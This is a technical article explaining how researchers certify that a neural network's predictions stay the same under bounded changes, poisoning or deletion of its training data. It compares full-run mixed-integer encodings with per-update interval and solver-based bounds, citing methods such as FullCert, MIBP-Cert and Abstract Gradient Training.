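# Splitting the formal certification of neural network training into smaller problems

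## What it means to certify a training run

Certifying a training run means proving that a property of the trained model holds for every allowed change to its training data. Suppose a company trains a spam filter on emails that people have labelled "spam" or "not spam". A check of a small sample suggests that up to 2% of the labels are wrong, but nobody knows which. The filter classifies one incoming email as spam. A certificate for that prediction would be a proof that the result stays the same whichever labels are wrong.

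The spam filter comes from Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni's *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023). In principle, the company could correct each possible set of wrong labels in turn, retrain, and check the prediction, but with 1,000 emails and 20 wrong labels there are more than 10⁴¹ such sets. The number of possible datasets is infinite when the uncertain quantity is continuous, as in another of the paper's examples, where an employer predicts salaries from records that may understate each woman's pay by up to $10,000. In the paper's illustration, a prediction of $73,000 for one new employee could have come out anywhere between $68,000 and $83,000.

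For linear regression, Meyer and colleagues can compute such ranges exactly. A closed formula gives the trained model, and each prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so the worst case comes from altering the labels with the largest effect on that sum. Neural networks have no such formula. Their parameters result from a long sequence of small updates, each starting where the previous one ended, and a proof has to cover the whole sequence.

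### The training run

Let the dataset D consist of N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ holds the features of an example and yᵢ its label. The model f(x, θ) computes an output from an input x and the parameters θ, which in a neural network are its weights and biases. A loss function L measures how far an output lies from the correct label. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, starts from initial parameters θ₀ and applies the same update again and again, each time with a batch B of examples:

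θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − (α / |B|) · Σ ∇L(f(xᵢ, θₜ₋₁), yᵢ), summed over the examples i in B

The gradient ∇L is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Each update averages the gradients of the batch and moves the parameters a small step in the opposite direction, and the learning rate α sets the length of the step. M(D) denotes the parameters after the last update.

A wrong label changes the gradient of its own example, which shifts the starting point of all later updates, including those that use only clean examples.

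The notation M(D) assumes that a dataset determines its trained model, but ordinary training also depends on random starting values and random shuffling. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, therefore fix the initial parameters, the order in which examples enter the batches, and the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the number of updates). A changed example replaces the original in the same batch. These assumptions are standard in the field, and a certificate obtained under them applies to a single random seed. Sosnin and colleagues note that relaxing them is possible but requires more computation and gives looser bounds.

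### The allowed changes

A perturbation model T(D) is the set of changed datasets for which the certificate must hold. It usually has a budget n, the largest number of training examples that may differ from the original. *Abstract Gradient Training* considers three kinds of perturbation. Under bounded changes, the features of up to n examples may change by at most ε and their labels by at most ν. Label flipping is the special case where the features stay fixed and a label may change class. Removal deletes up to n examples, as happens when people ask a company to delete their data. Substitution replaces up to n examples with arbitrary new ones, which models an attacker who can insert data during collection.

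Proving anything about substitution requires one more restriction, because an arbitrary example can have an arbitrarily large gradient, so a single one could move the parameters anywhere. *Abstract Gradient Training* clips every entry of each example's gradient to a fixed range, and its certificate holds only for training that uses this clipping. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) instead requires the new examples to lie in a bounded domain.

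*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) uses a perturbation model in which every training example can change by up to ε at once, with no budget. *MIBP-Cert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) accepts any perturbation model that can be written as linear, bilinear, logical or integer constraints, for instance that a feature may only increase or that examples of one class stay the same.

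No proof can check whether T(D) is the right set of datasets, because that is a judgement about the world. A certificate against 2% wrong labels gives no assurance if 3% are wrong. In the salary example, one analyst may assume that women's recorded pay is up to $10,000 too low, and another that men's is up to $10,000 too high. Both describe the same injustice, but they produce different sets of datasets, and Meyer and colleagues found that this choice can affect the conclusions.

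### The claim

Let P be the property that the trained model ought to have. The statement to prove is:

for all D′ in T(D), the parameters M(D′) satisfy P.

For a test input x with correct label y, P may be that the model predicts y. Sosnin and colleagues call a prediction with this guarantee certified correct. A weaker property is that the model predicts what it would have predicted if trained on the original data, whether or not that prediction is right. A prediction with this guarantee is certified stable. The spam filter question was about stability, and so is the question raised by data deletion. If a prediction would stay the same if any n training examples were removed, the operator can keep serving it while fewer than n deletion requests are outstanding.

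Certified accuracy is the share of test examples proved to be classified correctly for every allowed change to the training data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) computes it for a classifier that sorts retinal scans into normal and abnormal. The network was first trained without one rare disease class. That class was then added and the last part of the network retrained, allowing for the possibility that some of the new labels might be wrong. Certified accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the number of wrong labels allowed per batch reached about 600, a fifth of the new class's examples in the batch. Below that number, the retraining was guaranteed to have improved accuracy on the test examples.

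The claim can also be stated as an optimization problem. Let J be a function of the parameters that is positive when P fails, such as the margin by which the best wrong class outscores the right one. If the maximum of J(M(D′)) over all D′ in T(D) is below zero, P holds for every dataset in T(D). Each poisoned dataset an attacker tries gives only a lower bound on this maximum, so a failed attack does not prove that P holds. A certificate needs an upper bound, a value that J(M(D′)) cannot exceed for any D′ in T(D).

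### From datasets to parameters

The maximum over datasets is out of reach for the reason that defeated brute force, so certifiers move the problem into parameter space. The reachable parameter set consists of all parameter values at which training can arrive under the perturbation model:

R = { M(D′) : D′ in T(D) }

Computing R exactly is rarely possible either. Suppose, though, that some larger and simpler set Θ contains all of it. Then, whatever J may be,

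max of J(M(D′)) over D′ in T(D) ≤ max of J(θ) over θ in Θ.

The proof is that every M(D′) is in Θ, so the maximum on the right is taken over all the candidates on the left and possibly more. Therefore, if P holds for every θ in Θ, it holds for every model that training could have produced. This result is a theorem in both *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning* and *Abstract Gradient Training* and a proposition in *MIBP-Cert*. It requires only that Θ contain all reachable parameters. The conclusion is valid regardless of how Θ was found or how many unreachable parameters it also contains.

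Unreachable parameter settings in Θ can make the proof fail even when every reachable model has property P. The most common choice of Θ is a parameter box, which encloses the reachable parameter set with a lower and an upper bound for each parameter. A box takes only two numbers per parameter to store, but it can't represent relations between parameters. For example, a model might have two parameters and only two reachable settings, (0, 1) and (1, 0). The smallest box around them lets each parameter range from 0 to 1 independently, so it contains (1, 1), which no dataset produces. If P requires the two parameters to add up to less than 1.5, both reachable models have the property, but the proof over the box fails because (1, 1) does not.

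A small experiment in *Abstract Gradient Training* shows the same effect in a real training run. The half-moons dataset has 128 points in the plane, arranged in two interlocking crescents, and one label may be wrong. The model has ten parameters. Brute force works here because 128 retrainings cover all the flips. Sosnin and colleagues used an optimization solver to find the tightest possible box and compared it with these retrained models. For each of the ten parameters, some flip attained the lower bound and some flip attained the upper one. Even this box gave no certificate in a narrow strip of the plane where all the retrained models agreed, because it also contained combinations of parameter values that no single flip produces.

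To certify a prediction from a box, one bounds the model's score for each class over all θ in the box. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is stable. Tighter enclosures, such as polytopes, can exclude impossible combinations of parameter values that a box includes, but they take more computation.

### Sound and complete methods

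A method is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if it always certifies what is true, given enough time. Methods that rely on an enclosing set are sound but usually incomplete. When such a method fails on the spam email, it could mean either that some choice of wrong labels really does change the prediction or that the enclosure was too big.

The methods in *FullCert*, *MIBP-Cert* and *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning* are sound but incomplete. The 2026 paper by Sosnin and colleagues presents the first sound and complete method for gradient-based training, which gives the entire run to a solver as one problem. Its results give an idea of how much computing time completeness requires. With a linear model and 100 half-moons examples, the solver established the exact worst case within the one-hour limit only when fewer than six labels were flipped. With six or more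 flips, it ran out of time and returned a bound that was still sound but not shown to be exact.

The meaning of "certification" varies between papers. *Abstract Gradient Training* reserves "verification" for methods that are both sound and complete and "certification" for those that are only sound, whereas the title of the 2026 paper includes the phrase "exact certification".

### How the task differs from verifying a finished network

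Researchers have worked for much longer on a related problem, in which the network is already trained and only the input may change. The task is to verify that the network f(x′, θ) predicts y for all x′ within distance ε of x. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) state the problem this way in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, and note that solving it exactly is NP-hard and that difficult instances often remain infeasible with reasonable computing resources.

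In that problem the weights are constants, so the product of a layer's weights and the values arriving from the layer below is linear in the unknowns. In training certification the weights depend on the data that may have changed, so from the second update onwards both factors are unknown. This makes the product harder to bound, and the difficulty recurs in every layer, both in the forward pass that computes the prediction and in the backward pass that computes the gradients.

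In *FullCert*, Lorenz and colleagues explain that training is harder to certify than a finished network because an attacker on the training data can alter many examples together, while an attacker on a finished network can alter only one input, and because the chain of computation is far longer. *MIBP-Cert* also cites a proof that computing tight bounds on the final model is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem in Σ₂ᵖ, a class one level above NP.

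Two other lines of work have confusingly similar names. "Certified training", as Kaulen and colleagues and many others use the term, means training a network so that its behaviour under changed inputs is easier to verify afterwards, with the training data taken as given. In cryptography, a "proof of training", such as the one Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024) developed for deep networks, shows that a particular model was produced by running a declared algorithm on a particular dataset. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that this takes about 15 minutes per update for one image network.

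### Why the problem grows, and where to cut it

A network with 10,000 parameters might be trained for 1,000 updates on batches of 100 examples. Verifying one prediction of the finished network requires reasoning about a single forward pass with known weights, while certifying the training run requires reasoning about 100,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. Each update also produces 10,000 unknown parameter values that depend on the previous ones, for a total of ten million. The examples add further difficulty because any of them may be among the n that changed, and an example that returns in a later pass through the data must have the same change as before. The problem therefore grows with the number of updates, parameters and examples, and these factors multiply.

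Researchers split the certification problem in four ways. A split by iteration computes an enclosing set after each update, or after several updates, and starts the next stage from that set alone. A split by layer carries bounds through the network one layer at a time. A split by parameter minimizes and maximizes each parameter separately, which makes 2m problems for m parameters. A split by training example bounds each example's gradient separately, then combines the results over the batch using the budget n.

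The theorem about enclosing sets allows any of these splits, provided that the reassembled pieces still contain every reachable parameter value. Most methods combine several splits, and the fastest version of Abstract Gradient Training, which uses plain intervals throughout, combines all four. Each split loses some information about how the pieces depend on each other. For example, after a split by iteration, the box no longer records which labels were wrong in earlier batches, so the bound for the next batch has to allow for another n wrong labels, even if the earlier batches already contained all n.

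## The whole training run as one optimization problem

A certifier can keep all of this information by making none of these splits and giving the solver the entire run as a single problem, from the choice of changed examples to the final parameters. Sosnin and colleagues wrote out this problem in *Abstract Gradient Training* and completed the formulation in their 2026 paper. The problem is a mixed-integer quadratically constrained program (MIQCP), an optimization problem with yes/no variables and products of variables.

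### Building the problem

Each training example i has a yes/no variable sᵢ, which equals 1 if the example changes. For changes of up to ε in the features, the constraints on the changed features x̃ᵢ are

xᵢ − ε·sᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + ε·sᵢ, with s₁ + … + s_N ≤ n.

When sᵢ = 0, both limits equal xᵢ, so the example cannot change. A similar pair of inequalities constrains the label. Each example has only one sᵢ, however many batches it appears in, so the solver cannot change five examples in one pass through the data and five others in the next.

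The problem then contains a full forward pass for every example in every update's batch. A layer computes u = Wz + b from the values z of the layer below and passes on ReLU(u) = max(0, u). The ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the usual nonlinear step in such networks. Each one needs a yes/no variable a that equals 1 when the neuron is active (u > 0). From the second update onwards, the weights W are unknown, so Wz is a product of two variables.

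The backward pass starts from the gradient of the loss, and the encoding is exact only for certain losses. With squared error, the gradient 2(ŷ − y) is linear in the output ŷ and the label y. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yŷ) for labels of ±1, has the same shape as a ReLU and needs one more yes/no variable per example and update. Sosnin and colleagues note that cross-entropy, which is more common for classifiers, has no exact encoding of this kind. Further back in the network, the gradient passes through active neurons and stops at inactive ones, so the solver can reuse the variables a from the forward pass. The remaining steps multiply gradients by weights or by activations, which adds more products.

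Each update has its own copy of all the parameters, and the SGD update rule links each copy to the previous one. This constraint is linear because the gradients are already variables of the problem. Removal is an exception because the average runs only over the remaining examples, and their number depends on the sᵢ.

The last part of the problem is the quantity to maximize. *Abstract Gradient Training* minimizes and maximizes each final parameter in turn, which gives the tightest possible parameter box, and then checks predictions against the box. As the half-moons experiment showed, even that box contains combinations of parameter values that no dataset produces. In the 2026 paper, Sosnin and colleagues instead add a forward pass for every test input, using the final parameters, and maximize the number of wrong predictions. This method is complete because it uses no enclosing set at any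 step between the dataset and the prediction.

This maximum is the largest number of errors that a single changed dataset can cause. Suppose one set of label flips would make the model misclassify test point A and another would make it misclassify B, but no allowed set would do both. Certifying the two points separately then fails for both, even though the maximum is one error.

### Encoding a ReLU with big-M constants

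Solvers handle such problems by branch and bound. They first let each yes/no variable take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easier to solve and gives an optimistic bound on the answer. Solvers then set one variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in another, compute new bounds, and discard any branch whose bound is no better than the best solution found so far. The closer the relaxed problem is to the original, the earlier the solver can discard branches.

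The standard encoding of a ReLU needs two constants L and U such that L ≤ u ≤ U always holds. In the form that *DCEmbed* (2026) gives for trained networks, the constraints on the output z are:

z ≥ u, z ≥ 0, z ≤ u − L·(1 − a), z ≤ U·a.

If a = 1, the first and third constraints force z = u. If a = 0, the second and fourth force z = 0. L and U are called big-M constants because textbooks often use one large number M for both. A neuron with L ≥ 0 or U ≤ 0 needs no yes/no variable because its state is already certain.

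The constants have to be valid but need not be tight. *Computational Tradeoffs of Optimization-Based Bound Tightening in ReLU Networks* (2023) explains that loose constants leave the encoding correct but can slow the solver down, because they weaken the relaxation. For example, a neuron with u = 0 has a true output of 0, but when the relaxation lets a take fractional values, the constraints allow any output up to −UL / (U − L). This limit is 0.5 when L = −1 and U = 1, and 5 when L = −10 and U = 10. The solver has to branch to remove this error, both here and at thousands of other neurons.

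Tight constants are hard to obtain for a training run. Interval arithmetic can compute constants with little computation, bounding each neuron from the bounds on the layer below, but it ignores dependencies between neurons. *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) reports that the resulting constants typically grow exponentially with depth, even when the weights are known. A training run is a far longer computation, with a forward and a backward pass for every update and uncertain weights. The full-run problem is therefore exact in theory, but the solver starts from constants that retain much of the looseness of interval methods.

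### How large the problem becomes

Sosnin and colleagues give growth rates for a network with L layers (L no longer denotes the lower constant) of W neurons, trained for T updates with batches of B examples from a dataset of N examples with d features each. The table shows the exact problem and three simplified versions. One makes the yes/no variables continuous, one replaces the products with linear constraints, and one does both.

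| Version | Yes/no variables | Continuous variables | Constraints with products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact (MIQCP) | WLBT + N | W²LT + WLBT + Nd | W²LT + WLBT |
| Products replaced | WLBT + N | W²LBT + Nd | none |
| Yes/no variables made continuous | none | W²LT + WLBT + Nd | W²LT + WLBT |
| Both | none | W²LBT + Nd | none |

The term WLBT counts one ReLU for each neuron, example and update. For a small network with W = 20 and L = 2, trained for T = 50 updates on batches of B = 100, this gives 20 · 2 · 100 · 50 = 200,000 yes/no variables. A single update has 4,000, and a single example in a single update has 40. There are also N variables that select the changed examples, but they are few by comparison.

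The problem is in one respect easier than these counts suggest. Once the changed data are fixed, ordinary training determines every activation, gradient and parameter. With label flips, only the N selection variables are free. A general-purpose solver does not use this fact and can spend much of its time branching on variables that the data already determine.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* also avoids the factor T without splitting the problem. It replaces the sequence of updates with the neural tangent kernel, a formula that describes how very wide networks train. Certifying against label flipping then becomes one linear problem with yes/no variables. Sosnin and colleagues point out that the formula is exact only in the limit of infinite width, so the guarantees may be incomplete for networks of ordinary width.

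### Replacing products with linear constraints

The usual way to remove a product c = a·b is the McCormick envelope. If a lies between a₁ and a₂, and b between b₁ and b₂, then (a − a₁)(b − b₁) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives a lower limit on c that is linear in a and b:

c ≥ a₁b + ab₁ − a₁b₁.

The other three combinations of end points give another lower limit and two upper limits. The relaxed problem keeps these four inequalities and drops the equation c = a·b.

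The error depends on how wide the two intervals are. *Exact Spinal Optima and Numerical Bounds for the Single-Root Maximum Overhang Problem* (2026), which applies the envelope to a puzzle about stacking blocks, shows that the largest error in either direction is a quarter of the product of the two widths, reached at the centre of the box. For a weight between 0.9 and 1.1 and an activation between 0 and 2, that is 0.2 · 2 / 4 = 0.1. At the centre the true product is 1, and the envelope allows anything from 0.9 to 1.1. If the weight is known, its interval has width zero and the envelope is exact. The envelope therefore adds no error in the forward pass of the first update, since all training starts from the same θ₀. It adds more error in later updates as the weight intervals widen.

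Solvers also use these envelopes when solving the exact problem. They split the interval of a variable in two, build tighter envelopes on each half, and repeat. The envelope converges to the true product as the intervals shrink, as *Constrained Pricing under Finite Mixtures of Logit* (2026) notes for a pricing problem.

Removing the products makes each constraint simpler but the whole problem larger. A neuron adds up W products of weights and activations, which takes one constraint in the exact problem. A McCormick envelope handles only one product, so the linear version needs a separate variable and four inequalities for each. Activations differ between examples, so each example needs its own products, and their number grows as W²LBT. For the small network above, that is 4 million, compared with about 240,000 continuous variables in the exact problem, not counting the data.

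Sosnin and colleagues measured the effect on the half-moons run described earlier. They applied each version to the full run of 14 batches and added up the widths of the ten parameter intervals.

| Version, full run | Total width of the box | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 15.3 | 3,240 |
| Products replaced | 16.6 | 9,020 |
| Yes/no variables made continuous | 201.9 | 33,157 |
| Both | 207.7 | 157 |

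Replacing the products lost little precision here, but the solver took almost three times as long as on the exact problem. Making the yes/no variables continuous widened the box by a factor of 13. Fractional sᵢ let the solver spread one label flip over many examples, and fractional hinge variables let an example contribute part of its gradient, when in real training it contributes all or none. Only the version with both simplifications was fast, and its box was not much narrower than the one from plain intervals, which was 339.7 wide and took about two seconds to compute. The exact version also gave a narrower box than every variant that cut the run into windows, and it was faster than most of them, although a run this small favours the undivided problem.

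### What is known about the difficulty

Lorenz and colleagues call chaining their exact one-update encodings over the full training "computationally prohibitive". They cite *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) for the claim that computing tight bounds is Σ₂ᵖ-hard, but the theorem there is about a different problem, which involves no training algorithm or changed dataset. The problem is to decide, given a ReLU network and one input, whether there are parameters for which the prediction stays the same under every small change to that input. Marro and Lombardi prove that this problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, meaning that it is both Σ₂ᵖ-hard and in Σ₂ᵖ.

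Marro and Lombardi's question has two layers, because they ask whether parameters exist such that the prediction holds for all changed inputs. Bounding a trained parameter involves only one layer, which is whether an allowed dataset exists that pushes the parameter above a value c. Such a dataset can be checked by retraining on it and looking at the parameter. If the numbers have fixed precision, this check takes time polynomial in the length of the run, so the question is in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check. It could be Σ₂ᵖ-hard only if NP and Σ₂ᵖ were equal, and complexity theorists generally believe they are not. The cited theorem therefore does not establish the claim, which is probably false for training with a fixed seed.

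*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) proves a hardness result that does involve changed training labels. The problem is to decide whether an attacker can flip fewer than κ labels so that some linear classifier fits all the resulting labels and gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. This is NP-complete, by a reduction from vertex cover, a classic hard graph problem. The result also leaves out the training procedure, because any classifier that fits the data counts, whether or not gradient descent would find it. MIQCPs are NP-hard as a class, but that does not prove that the ones that arise from training are. The practical evidence that those are difficult comes from how solvers perform on them.

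### What the exact method has solved

The 2026 experiments used three small datasets: Iris with 80 training examples, Diabetes with 320, and Halfmoons with 100. Sosnin and colleagues gave the solver one hour and eight processor threads per problem. Every model was a single linear layer, so the problems contained no ReLUs. On Iris, training made four passes over the 80 examples, so the hinge loss required about 320 yes/no variables, compared with 200,000 ReLU variables for the small network above.

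Even at this size, the solver needed extra techniques, two of which change how the problem is divided. One tightens the big-M constants for the test predictions. Each prediction has its own constants, which limit the model's output on that test input and have the largest effect on the relaxation. To tighten them one by one, the solver would have to find the minimum and maximum output for each test input over the whole training run. For the 20 test inputs of Iris, that makes 40 problems, each about as hard as the original. Sosnin and colleagues instead use a single auxiliary input that may lie anywhere in a region enclosing all the test inputs. Its minimum and maximum output are valid limits for every test input, so two problems replace the 40. The shared limits must hold for every point in the region, which can make them looser, but the solver can spend twenty times as long on each problem,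 and the limits are valid even if it stops early. Dividing the test inputs into groups, for instance by class, gives tighter limits but requires two problems per group.

The other aid is for substitution. In the direct encoding, any of the N examples might be replaced by an arbitrary point, so the constants for every forward and backward pass have to allow for arbitrary data, even for examples that never change. The improved version keeps the original examples as fixed data with tight constants and adds n separate examples to represent the substitutes. Yes/no variables in the update constraint determine whether each original gradient is used or replaced by a substitute's. On Iris with n = 8, only the eight substitutes need loose constants, instead of all 80 examples.

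In that experiment, the auxiliary input tightened the constants considerably, and the separate variables tightened them further. Both made the proven limit on the damage fall faster, but they hardly helped the solver find strong attacks. To find such attacks, Sosnin and colleagues added a local search that swaps a few changed and unchanged examples, retrains the model on a graphics processor and passes any improvement to the solver. Together, the three additions substantially reduced the time needed to prove the optimum.

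On Halfmoons, the solver proved the optimum only for budgets of fewer than six label flips. Brute force can handle budgets almost as large. Sosnin and colleagues note that for budgets up to about four, the local search can find the exact optimum by trying every combination. There are about 75 million ways to choose five labels out of 100, and 1.2 billion ways to choose six.

The Diabetes result is harder to match by enumeration because up to 50 labels could each move by any amount up to 0.5. The solver found the label changes that maximize the average loss during training. These changes made the loss oscillate, so training did not settle. Six flips were too many on Halfmoons, but a budget of 50 was manageable here, probably in part because Diabetes is a regression task with squared error, which needs no yes/no variables for the loss.

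Earlier incomplete methods gave a certified accuracy of 0% in all of these settings, which Sosnin and colleagues attribute to the small datasets. On Iris, a method that bounds one update at a time has to allow for eight substitutes in each of the 16 batches of 20 examples. When batches contain thousands of examples, the same budget is a much smaller share of each batch, and the incomplete methods produce useful certificates. The exact method cannot yet run at that scale, so no experiment has compared it with them there.

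## Bounding the parameters after every update

Most certification methods split the full-run problem by iteration, computing a new parameter box after every update. Each smaller problem covers one update and needs only the current box and the next batch of examples. *FullCert*, *MIBP-Cert* and Abstract Gradient Training all work this way, but they differ in how precisely they bound each update.

### Why the final box is valid

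Let Uₜ(θ, B) denote the parameters that update t produces from starting parameters θ and batch B. The first box, Θ₀, contains only the initial parameters θ₀. For each update, the certifier then computes a box Θₜ such that

Uₜ(θ, B′) is in Θₜ for every θ in Θₜ₋₁ and every allowed changed batch B′.

For every dataset D′ in T(D), the parameters after update t lie in Θₜ. The proof is by induction. The claim is true before the first update because every run starts from θ₀. Suppose it is true after update t − 1. When training on D′, update t then starts from some θ in Θₜ₋₁ and uses the batch from D′. The certifier has covered every such combination of parameters and batch, so the updated parameters lie in Θₜ. After the last update, the box contains M(D′) for every allowed D′, so it encloses the reachable parameter set.

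Sosnin and colleagues prove this for Abstract Gradient Training in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning*. The argument does not depend on how the certifier finds Θₜ, so it covers both interval arithmetic and a solver that stops early and returns a dual bound. However, the allowed batches must include every batch that some D′ can supply, so each batch needs the full budget n.

### What the box leaves out

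A box does not capture relations between parameters. Ignoring these relations at the end of training loses some certificates, as the half-moons experiment showed. Ignoring them between updates does more harm, because the certifier also has to bound the gradients at parameter combinations that no dataset produces, and the next box has to enclose the results. Sosnin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that their bounds assume the worst case for every parameter at once, which no real attack could achieve. They add that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer epochs (passes through the data) than usual.

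They also compared their boxes with actual attacks on a network that predicts household electricity consumption. Each attack changed up to 2,000 examples per batch to try to push two randomly chosen parameters in a particular direction. The attacked runs stayed close to the clean one and well inside the boxes, though this may be partly because the attacks were weak.

The box also contains no information about the data that led to it. So when a run is split into single updates, the same example can change one way in the first epoch and the opposite way in the second, which the full-run problem of Sosnin and colleagues does not allow.

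A model with one parameter is enough to measure this loss. Let there be one training example with label y, and let the loss be (θ − y)²/2. The gradient is θ − y, so an update with step size α gives

θ′ = θ − α(θ − y) = (1 − α)θ + αy.

Suppose the label y can be anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1. With α = 1.5, the update is θ′ = −0.5θ + 1.5y. For any fixed label, training converges to θ = y, so the reachable values eventually span an interval of width 0.2. A certifier that bounds each update exactly, but doesn't track that the label is the same at every update, turns an interval of width w into one of width 0.5w + 0.3. These intervals converge to a width of 0.6, three times the true width, because they include runs in which the label alternates between −0.1 and 0.1.

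This loss disappears for step sizes below 1, because both coefficients in the update are then positive and the label that pushes θ highest in one update also does so in all the others. Using a smaller step in the same model therefore isolates a different source of error, within the update itself.

### How interval subtraction widens the box

Let α = 0.1, and let θ lie between l and u, an interval of width w = u − l. Interval arithmetic bounds the gradient first. Since y lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the gradient θ − y lies between l − 0.1 and u + 0.1. The new lower bound on θ is the lowest old value minus 0.1 times the highest gradient, and the new upper bound is the highest old value minus 0.1 times the lowest gradient:

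l − 0.1(u + 0.1) ≤ θ′ ≤ u − 0.1(l − 0.1).

The new width is w′ = 1.1w + 0.02. The lower bound combines θ = l with a gradient that occurs only at θ = u, although θ cannot have both values at once. An exact bound uses the same θ in both places, so that θ′ = 0.9θ + 0.1y and w′ = 0.9w + 0.02.

| Updates | Width, interval arithmetic | Width, exact update |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.130 |
| 50 | 23.3 | 0.199 |
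| 100 | 2,756 | 0.200 |

The exact widths settle at 0.2, the width of the true reachable set. The interval widths grow without limit, although every individual run converges.

*FullCert* computes its bounds with interval arithmetic throughout. The features of each training example start as intervals of radius ε, so the activations, losses, gradients and parameters become intervals too. Each update subtracts the gradient interval from the parameter interval, and the radius of the result is the sum of the two radii. Lorenz and colleagues point out that the parameter intervals can therefore only grow. The algorithm in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning* ends each update with the same subtraction, so its parameter intervals cannot shrink either, even when it bounds the gradients with a tighter method than plain interval arithmetic.

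Lorenz and colleagues also analyse when *FullCert* converges, in a proof sketch for a simplified convex problem. They follow a standard argument for gradient descent that tracks h = (θ − θ*)², the squared distance to the optimum θ*. With learning rate λ and objective J, one update changes this distance by

hₜ₊₁ − hₜ = −2λ(θₜ − θ*)∇J(θₜ) + λ²(∇J(θₜ))².

For ordinary training, the first term is negative because the gradient is positive to the right of the optimum and negative to the left. Assumptions about the learning rate and gradient size limit the second term. In the interval version, both the parameters and the optimum become intervals, since different datasets have different optima. The product in the first term is then guaranteed to be positive only while the two intervals do not overlap. Once they do, interval arithmetic can combine a θ on the left of the optimum with a gradient from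 the right. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that training starts to diverge as soon as the parameter interval contains the optimum.

In the one-parameter example with θ₀ = 1, the parameter interval first overlaps the interval of optima at update 12. This overlap does not by itself cause divergence, since the exact intervals also reach the optima, at update 17, and then settle around them. They settle because the exact update accounts for the gradient's dependence on θ, whereas interval subtraction treats the two as independent.

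Based on this analysis, Lorenz and colleagues recommend few updates and small steps. The first follows directly from the growing radii. The second is doubtful, because training with smaller steps takes more updates. Suppose training in the one-parameter example continues until the centre of the interval has covered 90% of the distance to zero. With a step of 0.01, this takes 230 updates and leaves an interval of width 1.77. With a step of 0.1, it takes 22 updates and the width is 1.43, and with a step of 0.5, it takes four updates and the width is 0.81.

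Smaller learning rates had no advantage in *FullCert*'s experiments. Certified accuracy was 71% with learning rates of 0.01 and 0.1, 75% with 1.0 and 72% with 10.0. Lorenz and colleagues suggest that faster convergence left fewer updates for errors to accumulate over. In Sosnin and colleagues' electricity experiments, a higher learning rate sped up training but also loosened the bounds faster.

### What FullCert could certify

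Lorenz and colleagues tested *FullCert* on two datasets. Two-Moons, a two-crescent dataset like half-moons, had 1,000 training points. MNIST 1/7 had 9,831 training images of handwritten ones and sevens. The networks had three layers and trained for up to 100 epochs in batches of 100. Because *FullCert* covers changes to both training and test data, every feature of every training example and of the test input could change by up to 0.001 on Two-Moons and 0.0001 on MNIST 1/7.

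Training from scratch gave a certified accuracy of 75% on Two-Moons and 60% on MNIST 1/7, which is low for a task that ordinary classifiers solve almost perfectly. Certified accuracy improved when the network first trained on 100 examples that were assumed to be unaltered, and it improved more the closer this pretraining brought the network to the optimum. That fits the convergence analysis, since a network that starts near the optimum has less distance to cover while training on uncertain data. However, this pretraining requires a set of examples that nobody could have altered.

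The size of the allowed change mattered most. Over ten random seeds, two-layer networks on Two-Moons reached the following certified accuracies:

| Allowed change ε | Mean certified accuracy | Standard deviation (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83.9% | 3.6 |
| 0.001 | 82.2% | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 71.5% | 11.2 |
| 0.1 | 36.7% | 14.8 |

For large ε, the results varied widely because training converged from some starting values but not others. At ε = 0.01, this variation makes the other comparisons hard to interpret. Networks with 10, 20, 30 and 40 nodes per layer reached 71.5%, 72.5%, 79% and 63%. Lorenz and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of size until looser bounds outweigh it, but such differences could also come from the random seeds. The differences between learning rates were even smaller.

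### Solving each update exactly

*MIBP-Cert* removes the error inside the update. For each update, Lorenz and colleagues give a solver a single problem that covers the whole batch, with the same kinds of constraints as the full-run problem. The starting parameters are variables that can take any value in the current box. The solver minimizes and maximizes each new parameter in turn, and these minimums and maximums are the bounds of the next box.

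In the equation θ′ = θ − λ∇J(θ), both θs on the right-hand side are now the same variable. In the one-parameter example, this gives the exact width 0.9w + 0.02. After each update, *MIBP-Cert* discards the links between the new parameters and the data, because keeping them would recreate the full-run problem.

In a small example network from the paper, exact bounding gives a tighter range than interval arithmetic even before the subtraction in the parameter update. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie between 0 and 2. One hidden neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), the other computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂), and the output is the second minus the first. Interval arithmetic bounds the first neuron between 0 and 4 and the second between 0 and 2, which puts the output between −4 and 2. But the second neuron can never exceed the first, because x₂ is never negative and so x₁ − x₂ is at most x₁ + x₂. The solver accounts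 for this and bounds the output between −4 and 0.

The tighter bound matters for the backward pass. With a correct label of 1, the hinge loss has a gradient of −1 for outputs below 1 and 0 for outputs above. Unlike the interval bound, the exact bound is tight enough to show that the output is below 1 whatever the example's features are, so the example contributes to the update.

### MIBP-Cert's results

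The paper describes the standard network in these experiments as having two layers with 20 neurons per layer. The stated total of 102 parameters for Two-Moons implies a single hidden layer of 20 neurons and an output layer with two outputs. Each update therefore requires solving 204 optimization problems, two per parameter. Training used 100 points in batches of 100, so each epoch was a single update, and training typically converged after 5 to 10 epochs.

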